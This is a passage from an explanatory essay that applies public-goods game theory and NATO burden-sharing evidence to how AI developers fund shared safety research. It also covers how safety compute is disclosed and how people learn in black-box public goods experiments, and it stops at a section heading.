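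Suppose A, B and C now care equally about the research but have budgets of 70, 50 and 20. Each values the money x that it keeps and the total research G at ln x + ln G. One more unit is worth 1/x if the developer keeps it and 1/G if it goes to research, so a contributor gives until the amount it keeps equals the total research. If only A and B contribute, their combined 120 is split equally between what A keeps, what B keeps and the research. Each share is 40, so A gives 30 and B gives 10. C has only 20, which is less than the research total of 40, so it keeps everything.

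If 10 units of wealth move from A to B, each then has 60, keeps 40 as before, and gives 20. An outsider who saw A's contribution fall from 30 to 20 might accuse A of slacking, but the total contributed to research is still 40.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof of this neutrality result. The equilibrium total depends only on the contributors' combined wealth, so moving wealth among them doesn't change it as long as none of them loses more than it had been giving. Neutrality also fails if the money goes to a non-contributor. If 9 units move from A to C, C keeps all of them, and the total falls to 37.

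The same reasoning applies to public funding. If a government taxes A and B 5 each and spends the 10 on safety research, each cuts its contribution by 5 and the total stays at 40. If the government takes the 10 from C instead, A and B together cut their contributions by only about 6.7, and the total rises to about 43.3. Economists say the public money "crowds out" private contributions, completely in the first case and by two-thirds in the second.

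The efficient total in this example is 70, and the benefit shares are 35 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. All three developers contribute less than their shares, whereas A contributed its full share in the first example. A, the richest, comes closest, giving 86% of its share, while B gives 40% and C gives nothing.

When developers differ in tastes as well as wealth, a single cut-off no longer works. *Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) instead ranks players by how much others would have to supply before each player stopped contributing. The player with the highest figure always contributes. The procedure then adds players in descending order, stopping at the first player for whom the existing contributors would supply at least that player's figure on their own. In the example, the figures are 70 for A, 50 for B and 20 for C. A alone would supply 35, which is below 50, so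 B contributes. A and B together would supply 40, which is above 20, so C does not.

The procedure identifies who free-rides, but it requires each player's budget and exact preferences. An outsider can find out a company's revenue, but the answer depends on how the company would trade that revenue against shared safety research, which is much harder to discover.

The theory also makes the implausible prediction that contributors with the same tastes keep the same amount for themselves however unequal their initial wealth, even if one is a technology giant and another a start-up. Faias and colleagues report that later work found that only the richest player contributes in large groups. Bernheim (1986) argued that such results count against the model's assumption that people care about their own contribution only because it adds to the total. Barbieri and Malueg found that when players do not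 know one another's incomes, public money can displace private contributions by an equal, smaller or larger amount.

A simpler reason to doubt that wealth matters much is that a company can often borrow or sell shares to fund an investment it expects to repay its cost, whereas a consumer who gives money away has less to spend on other things. If developers can raise money this way, each contributes according to its stake, as in the first example. Wealth would then matter mainly for developers that are short of cash or whose founders treat safety research as a cause they want to support.

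### Unequal costs

Some developers can do the same research more cheaply, perhaps because they already have the right staff or spare computing power. The economist Hal Varian, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, considered such differences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a study of computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. He found that when efforts add up and budgets are no constraint, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

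Suppose the stakes are again 6, 3 and 1, but B can do a unit of research for 0.75 while the others pay 1. B's ratio of stake to cost is 4, still below A's 6, so A supplies all 6 units. In Varian's terms, the "wrong" agent does the work, because B could have produced the same units for a quarter less.

If B's cost falls to 0.4, its ratio rises to 7.5. B now supplies 7.5 units, and A gives nothing because another unit is worth only 0.8 to it. B spends 3, which equals its benefit share. A, the developer with the most at stake, is now the free-rider and falls 6 below its benefit share. Olson's prediction therefore holds only if differences in cost are small compared with differences in stake. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this was true of military alliances, but nobody has shown that it is true of AI developers.

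### How contributions combine

All of these examples add the contributions together. Addition suits research that accumulates, such as collections of test questions or repeated checks of an earlier finding. Varian compares addition with two other rules that Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983. Under the weakest-link rule only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest does. In Varian's example of a city's defences, a wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point, but if there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

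The weakest-link rule fits some risks better than research. A person who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that provides it, so other developers' precautions cannot make up for one developer's carelessness. Likewise, if several developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief can target the developer with the worst security. In these cases, a developer's contribution is mostly safety work on its own models.

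The stakes are again 6, 3 and 1, with a cost of 1 per unit, but the benefit now depends on the smallest of the three efforts. C would never go beyond 1, and A and B gain nothing by going further than C. If all three make an effort of 1, none of them wants to change. The same is true at any lower shared level, since one developer cannot raise the minimum alone. There are therefore many Nash equilibria, and all three developers prefer the one at 1.

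Contributing nothing is no longer a dominant strategy. A does best to match the others if they contribute, and to contribute nothing only if one of them contributes nothing. The danger is that each developer holds back because it expects another to, even though A would contribute if it were sure the others would.

The efficient level is about 3.3 from each developer, at a total cost of 10. The benefit shares are still 6, 3 and 1. C spends 1 and so pays its full share, even though its low stake keeps safety low for everyone, while A spends 5 less than its share and B spends 2 less. By the benefit-share benchmark, the under-contributors are now A and B, which have the most at stake and ought to be helping C pay for better precautions. An outsider who looked only at the level of safety would probably blame C.

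More developers make this problem worse, because the level depends on the developer with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and each newcomer's ratio could be lower still. When contributions add up, newcomers have the opposite effect, because one of them may have a higher ratio than any existing developer. Varian shows that if all players are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is efficient, however many players there are.

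A breakthrough may follow the best-shot rule. If one developer published a reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model, less reliable methods would add little. With stakes of 6, 3 and 1, A can supply 6 while the others supply nothing, just as when contributions add up, and Varian treats the two cases as equivalent. But there is a second equilibrium, in which B supplies 3 and A supplies nothing. A could not add to B's result and would have to pay for a better one from scratch. Its best improvement would cost 6 and raise the result from 3 to 6, which is worth only about 4.2 to A.

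A would prefer that second equilibrium, because it nets 6.59 if B does the work but only 4.75 if it does the work itself. B would much rather that A did it. Each has a reason to wait for the other, but if neither acts they both get nothing, so waiting is not a dominant strategy either. The model does not predict which of them will do the work.

| What counts | Contributions of A, B and C in equilibrium | Efficient outcome | Below their benefit shares |
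|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 6, 0, 0 | 10 in total | B and C |
| The smallest effort | 1, 1, 1 at best | About 3.3 each | A and B |
| The best single result | 6, 0, 0 or 0, 3, 0 | 10 from one developer | B and C, or A and C |

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected people to free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which participants chose one after another, strongly confirmed this.

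The order of choices can also change who contributes. Suppose contributions add up again, but A chooses first and the others see what it does. If A gives nothing, B will contribute 3 units. That leaves A with 6.59, compared with 4.75 if it supplies 6 units itself, so A gives nothing and the total drops from 6 to 3. Varian proves that choosing in turn never produces more of the good than choosing at the same time, and sometimes produces less. A's strategy works only if it can commit to giving nothing, because once B had contributed 3 units, A would be tempted to add another 3.

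Giving nothing is a dominant strategy only if even the first unit of research is worth less to the developer than it costs, as in the linear game.

### The evidence from NATO

The best-known field test of Olson's argument concerns NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries. Deterring an attack protects all the allies, whichever of them pays. Olson and Zeckhauser measured each ally's stake by its national income and predicted that larger allies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

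In 1964 the United States, the largest economy in the alliance, spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Across fourteen allies, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In 1960 it was 0.64. Both correlations were statistically significant.

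Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy and spent the second-highest percentage, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser cited it as an ally with a private reason to arm, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to 0.73.

They also compared military budgets with spending on shared depots and pipelines, which the allies funded according to negotiated percentages. An ally that wanted another pipeline paid only its agreed part of the cost. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the allies' combined national income and 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. Allies with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller percentage of that income on the facilities (rank correlation −0.54). The percentage rule may explain this, but so may the facilities' location in continental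 Europe, where the host countries, mostly smaller allies, gained foreign earnings from them and eventually owned them.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large ally could do little to make the others contribute by threatening to withdraw, because it values the alliance most and would hurt itself most by leaving. Developer A is in a stronger position to make such a threat, because B would partly replace its research. If A stopped and B funded 3 units, A would come out ahead, but B would first have to believe that A would not make up the difference.

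Later tests have been much less favourable. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, ran the same kind of rank test and found almost no evidence that rich allies bore part of poor allies' share of the defence burden between 1999 and 2009, though the first sign of it appeared in 2010. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarizes a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economy free-ride.

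*Free-riding in alliances* identifies a problem with the original test. Large countries have wider military interests than small ones, so they would probably spend a larger percentage of their income even if no ally were free-riding. The United States had 52% of the allies' combined income in 2025 and accounted for 60% of their military spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, but some of that spending serves American aims in other parts of the world. The same problem would arise with developers. A company with many products has more reasons to study AI safety than a company with one, so a larger safety budget would not show that its rivals were free-riding.

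By 2026 the ranking was very different from that of 1964. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives NATO's estimates for the year. Lithuania spends the largest share of its income on defence, at 5.33%, followed by Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. The United States spends a little over 3%. The four leaders are all close to Russia, and three of them are small.

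This fits the theory if Lithuania has more at stake because of its location. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more. But inferring an ally's stake from its spending makes the theory unfalsifiable. The 1964 test was a real test because national income can be measured separately from defence spending.

Pledges have also affected how much allies contribute. In 2014 the allies agreed to aim for defense spending of 2% of income. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), 3 allies met that target in 2014, 7 in 2022, and all 31 with armed forces in 2025. ICDS gives revised figures for 2025 in which Czechia, Slovenia and Albania missed it. Most of the increase came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so greater fear of attack probably did more than the pledge to raise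 spending.

Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that allies lose when one of them falls to the enemy, whereas a company may gain when a competitor goes out of business. NATO differs from the AI industry in this respect.

### What each difference predicts

If contributions add up and budgets are no constraint, the developer with the highest expected benefit relative to its research costs pays for everything. The expected benefit is the loss a developer would suffer in a disaster multiplied by how likely it thinks the research is to prevent one. The developer with the most to lose may also be the most sceptical, so it will not necessarily be the one that pays.

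The table shows which developers the theory predicts will contribute least relative to their share of the benefits, assuming that developers differ in only one trait and that their contributions add together. It leaves out private benefits, patience, visibility to rivals and position in the race, all of which could change the predictions.

| Trait | Predicted under-contributor | What would upset the prediction |
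|---|---|---|
| Stake | Developers with less to lose | If the least careful developer decides the outcome, those with more to lose fall further below their shares |
| Wealth | Poorer developers, with those below the cut-off giving nothing | Developers that can raise money for any research that repays its cost |
| Cost of research | Developers with higher costs | A stake large enough to outweigh the higher cost |
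| Belief in the risk | Developers that think a disaster less likely | Using their own estimates, which make their benefit shares small or zero |

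## What changes when contributions cannot be seen

A developer's stake, wealth and costs affect its choice even if the game is played only once. But Premise 3, that developers cannot see one another's contributions, makes no difference in a single round of the linear game.

In the worked example with four players, 20 units each and m = 0.4, giving nothing beats giving 20 by 12 units whatever the other three do, so letting the players watch one another gives none of them a reason to choose differently. The result is the same if they choose in turn and see every earlier gift. The last player gives nothing regardless. The third player knows this, so it cannot influence anyone by giving, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. (Volunteers in experiments often do respond to what they see others give, but that is evidence against the model's account of their motives.)

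Observation can matter in a single round when a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If safety depends on the least careful developer, a developer that sees its rivals taking precautions has a reason to match them. But observation can also reduce total contributions. In the example with stakes of 6, 3 and 1, the total fell from 6 to 3 when the developer with the most at stake could publicly commit first to giving nothing.

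In the linear game, secrecy can lower contributions only by changing the payoffs or by affecting later rounds. It might change the payoffs by removing the reputational benefit of contributing. Suppose that for each unit a player contributes, it gets back 0.4 through the project and 0.7 privately, including 0.2 from recruits and customers who admire its generosity. If nobody can see the contribution, the 0.2 disappears, the return drops from 1.1 to 0.9, and every player switches from giving everything to giving nothing.

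Regulation also depends on visibility. Without private returns, a player saves 0.6 on each unit it holds back, so a fine deters holding back only if the expected fine is at least 0.6 per unit. A regulator that catches one case in four has to charge 2.4 per unit, and one that catches one case in ten has to charge 6.

### Repeated play

People who blame secrecy for free-riding usually have repeated play in mind. Suppose the four players expect to keep playing with no known last round. Each gives all 20 units until the group detects that someone has held back, and from then on nobody gives anything.

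Whether this threat works depends on two numbers. The detection chance q is the probability that the group notices a defection in the round it happens. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit received next round, so a patient player has a d close to 1. We assume for now that there are no false alarms.

A player who holds back its 20 units for one round gains 12. With probability q the others notice, and from the next round onwards the player gets 20 a round instead of 32. Losing 12 in every future round is equivalent to losing 12 × d/(1 − d) today. The player therefore keeps giving if q times that loss is at least the 12 it would gain. For each unit of endowment, the gain is 1 − m and the loss per round is mn − 1, so the general condition for cooperation is

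d × q × (mn − 1) ≥ (1 − d) × (1 − m).

In the worked example, mn − 1 and 1 − m are both 0.6 and cancel out, which leaves d ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the others always detect a defection, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. If they detect one defection in four, the discount factor must be at least 0.8, and if they detect one in ten, about 0.91.

Suppose each round lasts a year. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a d of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so a one-in-ten chance of detection is just enough to keep it contributing. But d also depends on the chance that the game ends. If the same company thinks there is a 30% chance each year that the arrangement will stop mattering, perhaps because one developer has pulled far ahead, its d falls to about 0.64, and the chance of detection needed to keep it contributing rises to 57%.

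Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Everyone giving nothing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a player who expects the others to give nothing can only lose by giving.

### The least patient and the least visible

The repeated game does predict which developer will defect first if the developers differ in patience or visibility. Suppose the detection chance is 0.25, three developers have a d of 0.9, and the fourth has a d of 0.7. The threshold is 0.8, so only the fourth does better by defecting. Or suppose all four have a d of 0.85, but the group would detect a defection by any one of the first three with probability 0.3 and by the fourth with probability only 0.1. The threshold is then 0.77 for the first three and 0.91 for the fourth, so only the fourth, the least visible developer, defects.

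The other three can carry on alone, but each then gets only 24 a round, against 20 with no project, so each has less to lose if the arrangement collapses. In the example with unequal patience, they would need a d of at least 0.92 and have only 0.9, so all contributions stop. An outsider who arrives later finds four developers giving nothing and cannot tell which of them caused the collapse.

The three patient developers could avoid this by asking the fourth for 10 units instead of 20. The fourth would then have less to gain by defecting and more to lose, and the others would still be better off than without the fourth.

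| Arrangement | Lowest d if q = 1 | Lowest d if q = 0.25 | Lowest d if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Three give 20, the fourth gives nothing | 0.75 for the three | 0.92 for the three | 0.97 for the three |
| Three give 20, the fourth gives 10 | 0.60 for the three, 0.25 for the fourth | 0.86 for the three, 0.57 for the fourth | 0.94 for the three, 0.77 for the fourth |

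With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 and a detection chance of 0.25, the last arrangement holds and the project receives 70 units. The impatient developer gives half as much as its peers, but it gives what it agreed to, and the others prefer this to losing it. An agreement can therefore last partly because one developer contributes less than its peers.

To use any of this, an outsider needs to know how patient each developer is. A developer short of cash may care less about later years than one with a secure business, but this is a guess, and a rich developer that expects a decisive lead within two years might be the least patient of all. Another reason visibility is a poor predictor is that developers partly choose it. A developer that discloses little may be hiding a small contribution or protecting a large one that is commercially sensitive.

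### What the total reveals

Players who cannot see one another's contributions can still see what they receive. A player who gives 20 units and gets back 24 instead of 32 can work out that the project holds 60, so somebody has kept 20. The player does not need to know who it was to carry out the threat to stop giving. Hiding individual contributions in the linear game therefore leaves the chance of detection at 1. That chance falls only if the benefits are also hard to measure or depend partly on luck.

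Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not how much the others have produced. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly exceeded its quota, or only that demand was weak. In the model, firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete normally for a fixed time before restricting output again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand can still set off a price war. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they must respond to low prices anyway because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

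The equivalent for safety research would be a year in which developers published few useful findings. The problems may have been hard, or a developer may have cut its safety team. If the developers responded by no longer sharing research, they would all look like free-riders, even if none of them had cheated.

To add false alarms to the worked example, let f be the probability that a round in which everyone contributed sets off the punishment, and let q now be the probability that a round with a defection does so. The condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q at 0.25, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 raises the required discount factor from 0.80 to 0.87. At that rate, cooperation also ends after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. If f reaches half of q, no player is patient enough for the threat to work.

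Greater patience does not always solve the problem in other models either. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, constructed a partnership with imperfect monitoring in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed margin, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all.

Group size also matters once there is noise. In *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) found that if players never make mistakes, a single yes-or-no signal that somebody has defected can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. If each player sometimes fails by accident, the information needed grows in proportion to the number of players. They also found that sanctions aimed at individuals work far better than collective ones, even when information is scarce.

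David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so they are much closer to the two neighbours. Still, refusing to contribute any more is a collective punishment, which hurts the developers that kept their word as much as the one that broke it. An individual sanction, such as expelling a member from a club that shares warnings, requires the others to know who held back. Hidden contributions do the most damage to individual sanctions, because the others cannot identify that developer from the total.

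### Unseen work on uncertain projects

In the repeated linear game, each unit of effort adds a known amount to the project. Research, by contrast, may produce nothing for years, and it may be unclear whether the problem has a solution. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models a team in this position. Success would benefit every member, but each bears the burden of its own work. Members cannot see how hard the others are working, only whether the project has succeeded.

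Everyone becomes less hopeful as attempts fail. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a reliable test for hidden goals in a model is possible, and that if it is, each year of work by one team has a 20% chance of finding it. The first team-year therefore has a 10% chance of success. After five team-years without a result, their estimate of the chance that the test is possible falls to about 25%, and the next team-year has about a 5% chance of success.

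Each developer therefore has a reason to let the others go first. If they succeed, it gets the test for free, and if they fail, it has saved its money and learned that the project is less promising than it looked. Bonatti and Hörner found that this kind of free-riding reduces the total amount of work and also delays it. Collaboration dwindles over time but never completely stops while the project remains unfinished. The expected delay grows with the number of participants.

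For safety research, a delay can be as harmful as a shortfall. A test for hidden goals is worth much less if it arrives after developers have deployed the models that needed testing. A count of each developer's contributions over ten years could fail to show such a delay, since all the work might be done by the end of that period.

Deadlines help in this model because they leave developers less time to wait for others. Better monitoring does not necessarily help. If a developer visibly does nothing, the others know that fewer attempts have failed than they had expected. This keeps them more hopeful and more willing to work later, so the idle developer can benefit from being seen.

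The conclusion depends on the kind of project. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (2016), Bonatti and Hörner analysed activities that look safe until a public breakdown proves they are not. An AI example might be a new training method that several developers are trying. If they cannot see how much the others have used it, they cannot tell how reassuring the lack of breakdowns should be, so their beliefs diverge and they stop at different times. In this model, the developers are better off when they can see one another's actions.

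Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, compared projects by whether past work makes further work look more or less productive. On a speculative project, each failed attempt makes the next less likely to succeed, which discourages everyone and adds to free-riding. On a task whose size is roughly known, such as assembling a large set of test questions, each piece of work brings completion closer and makes further effort more productive. This partly offsets free-riding, but the team still works less than would be best for it as a whole. Hidden effort should therefore harm a speculative search for a new alignment method more than the routine building of tests.

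### Inputs, released outputs and withheld findings

How well premise 3 fits AI developers depends on what counts as a contribution. The inputs to safety research are staff time, money and computing power. The released outputs are papers, tools and data that other developers can use. Withheld findings are results that a developer keeps to itself.

Released outputs are visible because rivals cannot use a paper they cannot see. If a developer stops publishing safety research, people who follow the field will eventually notice. Suppose they take a full year but are certain to notice by then. In the worked example, a discount factor of 0.5 a year is then enough to sustain contributions, and few companies value next year's earnings at less than half of this year's. It is therefore hard to argue that developers share little research because nobody would notice if they shared more.

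The quality of the outputs is much less visible than their number. A developer could keep publishing as many papers while moving its best researchers to private work on its own models. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) quotes the economist Paul Geroski's warning that partners in joint research may invest less than they promised, divert the staff they assigned to it, or send weaker researchers.

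Curello's model gives a further reason to doubt that visible results are enough to sustain a threat of punishment. In it, several identical firms improve a shared technology. Each firm sees every improvement, its size and who made it, but not how hard the others work. In the only equilibrium in which the firms always behave alike, their effort depends solely on how good the technology already is, so they never punish anyone for a poor record. This holds even if the record of improvements is a very precise, but not perfect, guide to total effort.

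In the same model, as the shared technology improves, firms spend more time using it and less on improving it further. A small advance can reduce effort so much that every firm ends up worse off, so firms may prefer to hide small advances and refine them in private until they have something substantial. Concealment is wasteful because others go without the benefit and may repeat the work, but Curello shows that all the firms can still gain from it on average. Similarly, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, found that when a deadline is close, partners who have succeeded keep quiet about it so that the others go on working.

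AI developers have a more obvious motive, which is to avoid helping competitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The evidence concerned the pace of AI research, not safety methods, but a safety method that also improves models would be sensitive for the same reason. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which they would not know if no outsider had seen it.

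Hidden effort is less of a problem if rewards can depend on results. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, shows that collaborators on a risky project can achieve the efficient amount of effort without observing one another, if whoever makes the breakthrough gets a different share of the payoff than the others do. Scientific credit might work a little like this for published safety research, but a developer gets no credit for findings it withholds and little for checking other people's.

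Disclosure can also be reciprocal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The following month Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that developers rarely share such data. These figures concern hidden capabilities rather than hidden contributions, but the exchange shows that developers can respond to one another's openness, as cooperation in a repeated game requires.

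### Why safety compute is hard to measure

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power, which looks like the easiest input to measure because chips are countable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If 5% of that capacity had gone to safety research, that would be about 87,000 chips. The 90% range is more than ten times as wide, so nobody could find the amount used for safety research by subtracting other uses from the estimated total.

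Knowing the total exactly would not show how much goes to safety research, because the same chips can also be used for capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research. For example, a single run of training on human feedback serves both purposes. Gan also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use.

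Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They concede that they cannot precisely separate capability work from other work. They would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. In their example disclosure, capability research takes 64% of compute, while other research and the systems that check for misuse take 4% each.

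Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of calling work capability research. Both proposals are meant to help slow AI development. The rule makes sense for that purpose because a developer could otherwise relabel its capability research as safety research.

The same rule would be misleading in a search for free-riders. Suppose two developers each spend 10% of their compute on safety. One studies human feedback, and the other tests whether models can help make weapons. Under the rule, the first would report no safety research and the second would report 10%. This result is partly defensible, because human feedback research pays for itself and a company would do it anyway. But if the first developer published all its methods and the second published nothing, the rule would rank their contributions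 to shared research in the wrong order.

### What companies and the law disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it allocates compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the company's own estimate for a single week, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

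Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the July week was typical, safety work took less than $600 million of that, because part of the total was spent on serving customers. It is unknown how much of the safety work produced anything other developers could use.

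Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said in August its new monitoring adds about a fifth to compute use. This monitoring is safety work on OpenAI's own models, and the percentage has a different base from Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's figure relates to running costs and Anthropic's to a research budget, so the two don't show that OpenAI contributes three times as much.

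Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent US state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks. Such descriptions help outsiders judge whether a developer is careful with its own models, but even a complete description may give no figure for research that helps others. Dean and Larsen suggest including compute figures in the SB 53 frameworks at first, then moving them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement would bring real liability.

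## Experiments on contributing with little information

Premise 4 is that developers, like the players in the model, work out their own interest correctly and pursue nothing else. Nobody has run a public goods experiment with AI companies as the players, but economists and biologists have run hundreds with people. In some of these, the players knew almost nothing about the game.

### What volunteers do

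*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined the results of 237 linear public goods games with 17,940 participants, excluding games that allowed punishment or communication. On average, people gave 49% of their endowment in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each round after that. At that rate, the average contribution would be about 27% by the tenth round. The model's prediction of zero is therefore far off at first but becomes more accurate as people gain practice.

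Individual contributions vary widely around the average. When Fehr and Gächter kept the same groups of four together for ten rounds, about half of the participants gave nothing in the last round. Other people keep giving whatever happens, though few give everything.

The decline has two main explanations. One is payoff-based learning, in which participants adjust their choices by trial and error, based only on their own earnings. On this account, many start out confused about the game and gradually discover that giving costs them money. The other is conditional cooperation, in which participants contribute more when they see or expect others to contribute more. Under this explanation, they understand the game and are willing to contribute, but cut back when they find that some of the group are contributing less.

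Hiding others' contributions should change what people do if they respond to those contributions, but it should make little difference if they respond only to their own earnings.

### The black box

In a 2013 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West tried to separate the explanations by having people play the game without knowing that it was a game. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the design and analyses the individual choices. The 236 participants played for 20 rounds, in new groups of four each round, and each player received 40 coins a round. In some games m was 0.4, and in others it was 1.6, which made giving everything the dominant strategy.

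In the black box version, the instructions said that players could keep their coins or put some into a "black box", which would use a mathematical function with a random component to determine how many coins to pay out. Nobody told the players that they were in an ordinary public goods game with three other people, whose contributions caused the apparent randomness. After each round, players saw only their own earnings.

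Participants also played the game with full instructions. In a standard version, after each round they saw what their groupmates had given. In an enhanced version, they also saw their groupmates' earnings.

When m was 0.4, the black box and the standard game produced nearly the same averages. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* that contributions in both began at 40–50% of the endowment and fell to about 15%. By the last round most players gave nothing, although about 4% still gave everything. People who did not know they were in a group moved towards the equilibrium about as fast as people who knew the rules and could watch one another.

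Contributions collapsed just as far when players had full information, so missing information cannot by itself explain the collapse. The black box also shows that a group can end up free-riding without anyone deciding to, since its players did not know about the public good.

Burton-Chellew and West accept that the resemblance between the two curves does not prove that the informed players were learning by trial and error, since similar curves can have different causes. Information also clearly affected how much people gave and how quickly they approached the equilibrium when m was 1.6. When m was 0.4, players who could see their groupmates' earnings, which make it obvious that those who give least earn most, gave less than players who saw only contributions.

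### How people learn in the dark

Nax and colleagues looked for patterns in how black box players changed their contributions from one round to the next. They found five:

- Players were more likely to stick with a contribution if their earnings had held steady or risen. They repeated it 33% of the time in that case, and 23% of the time after a fall in earnings.
- When they did make a change, it was bigger after a fall. The average change was 11.4 coins, against 9.2 otherwise.
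- Their changes were also more erratic after a fall, with a standard deviation of 15.6 coins instead of 13.6.
- If a change was followed by lower earnings, they went back to their previous contribution 21% of the time. If it was followed by steady or higher earnings, they went back only 8% of the time.
- They tended to reverse a move that seemed to have failed. After raising a contribution and earning less, they cut it by an average of 6.5 coins. After raising it and earning as much or more, they cut it by only 1.6.

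A player can do all of this without understanding the game, as long as they remember the last few rounds. Yet theorists have shown that such rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in many types of game. Nax and colleagues found broadly the same habits in people who had full instructions.

Trial and error works only if players can see the effect of their own choices. In a group of three with 20 coins each and m = 0.4, giving all 20 coins costs a player 12, while the other two can add up to 16 coins to that player's earnings. The player's own choice therefore accounts for 12 of the 28 coins by which the earnings can vary, or 43%. With twelve players it accounts for only 12 coins out of 100, because the other eleven can add up to 88. Raising m to 0.8 in a group of three has a similar effect, because a full contribution then costs the player only 4 coins and the others can add up to 32.

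Burton-Chellew and West tested these three cases in new black-box experiments. In the 2022 experiment, they replaced the other players with computers that gave random amounts, and let some participants continue for 40 rounds instead of 16.

| Group size | m | Player's own share of the variation in earnings | Last gift out of 20, after 16 rounds with people | After 16 rounds with computers | After 40 rounds with computers |
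|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 3.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

In the two harder cases, players were still contributing about half their coins after 16 rounds, roughly what one would expect if they had learned nothing. After 40 rounds they had learned to contribute less, but their contributions were still far from zero.

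The 237 ordinary games followed the same pattern. Contributions fell more slowly where players had less influence over their own earnings, and this influence mattered less when players could see how much their groupmates earned. Burton-Chellew and West also tried explanations based on fairness or generosity, but none predicted the differences between games as well as players' influence over their own earnings did.

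If people learn to free-ride from their own earnings, confusing feedback keeps contributions up because it stops them from finding out that contributing lowers their earnings. This is the opposite of the usual worry that secrecy reduces contributions.

### The case for conditional cooperation

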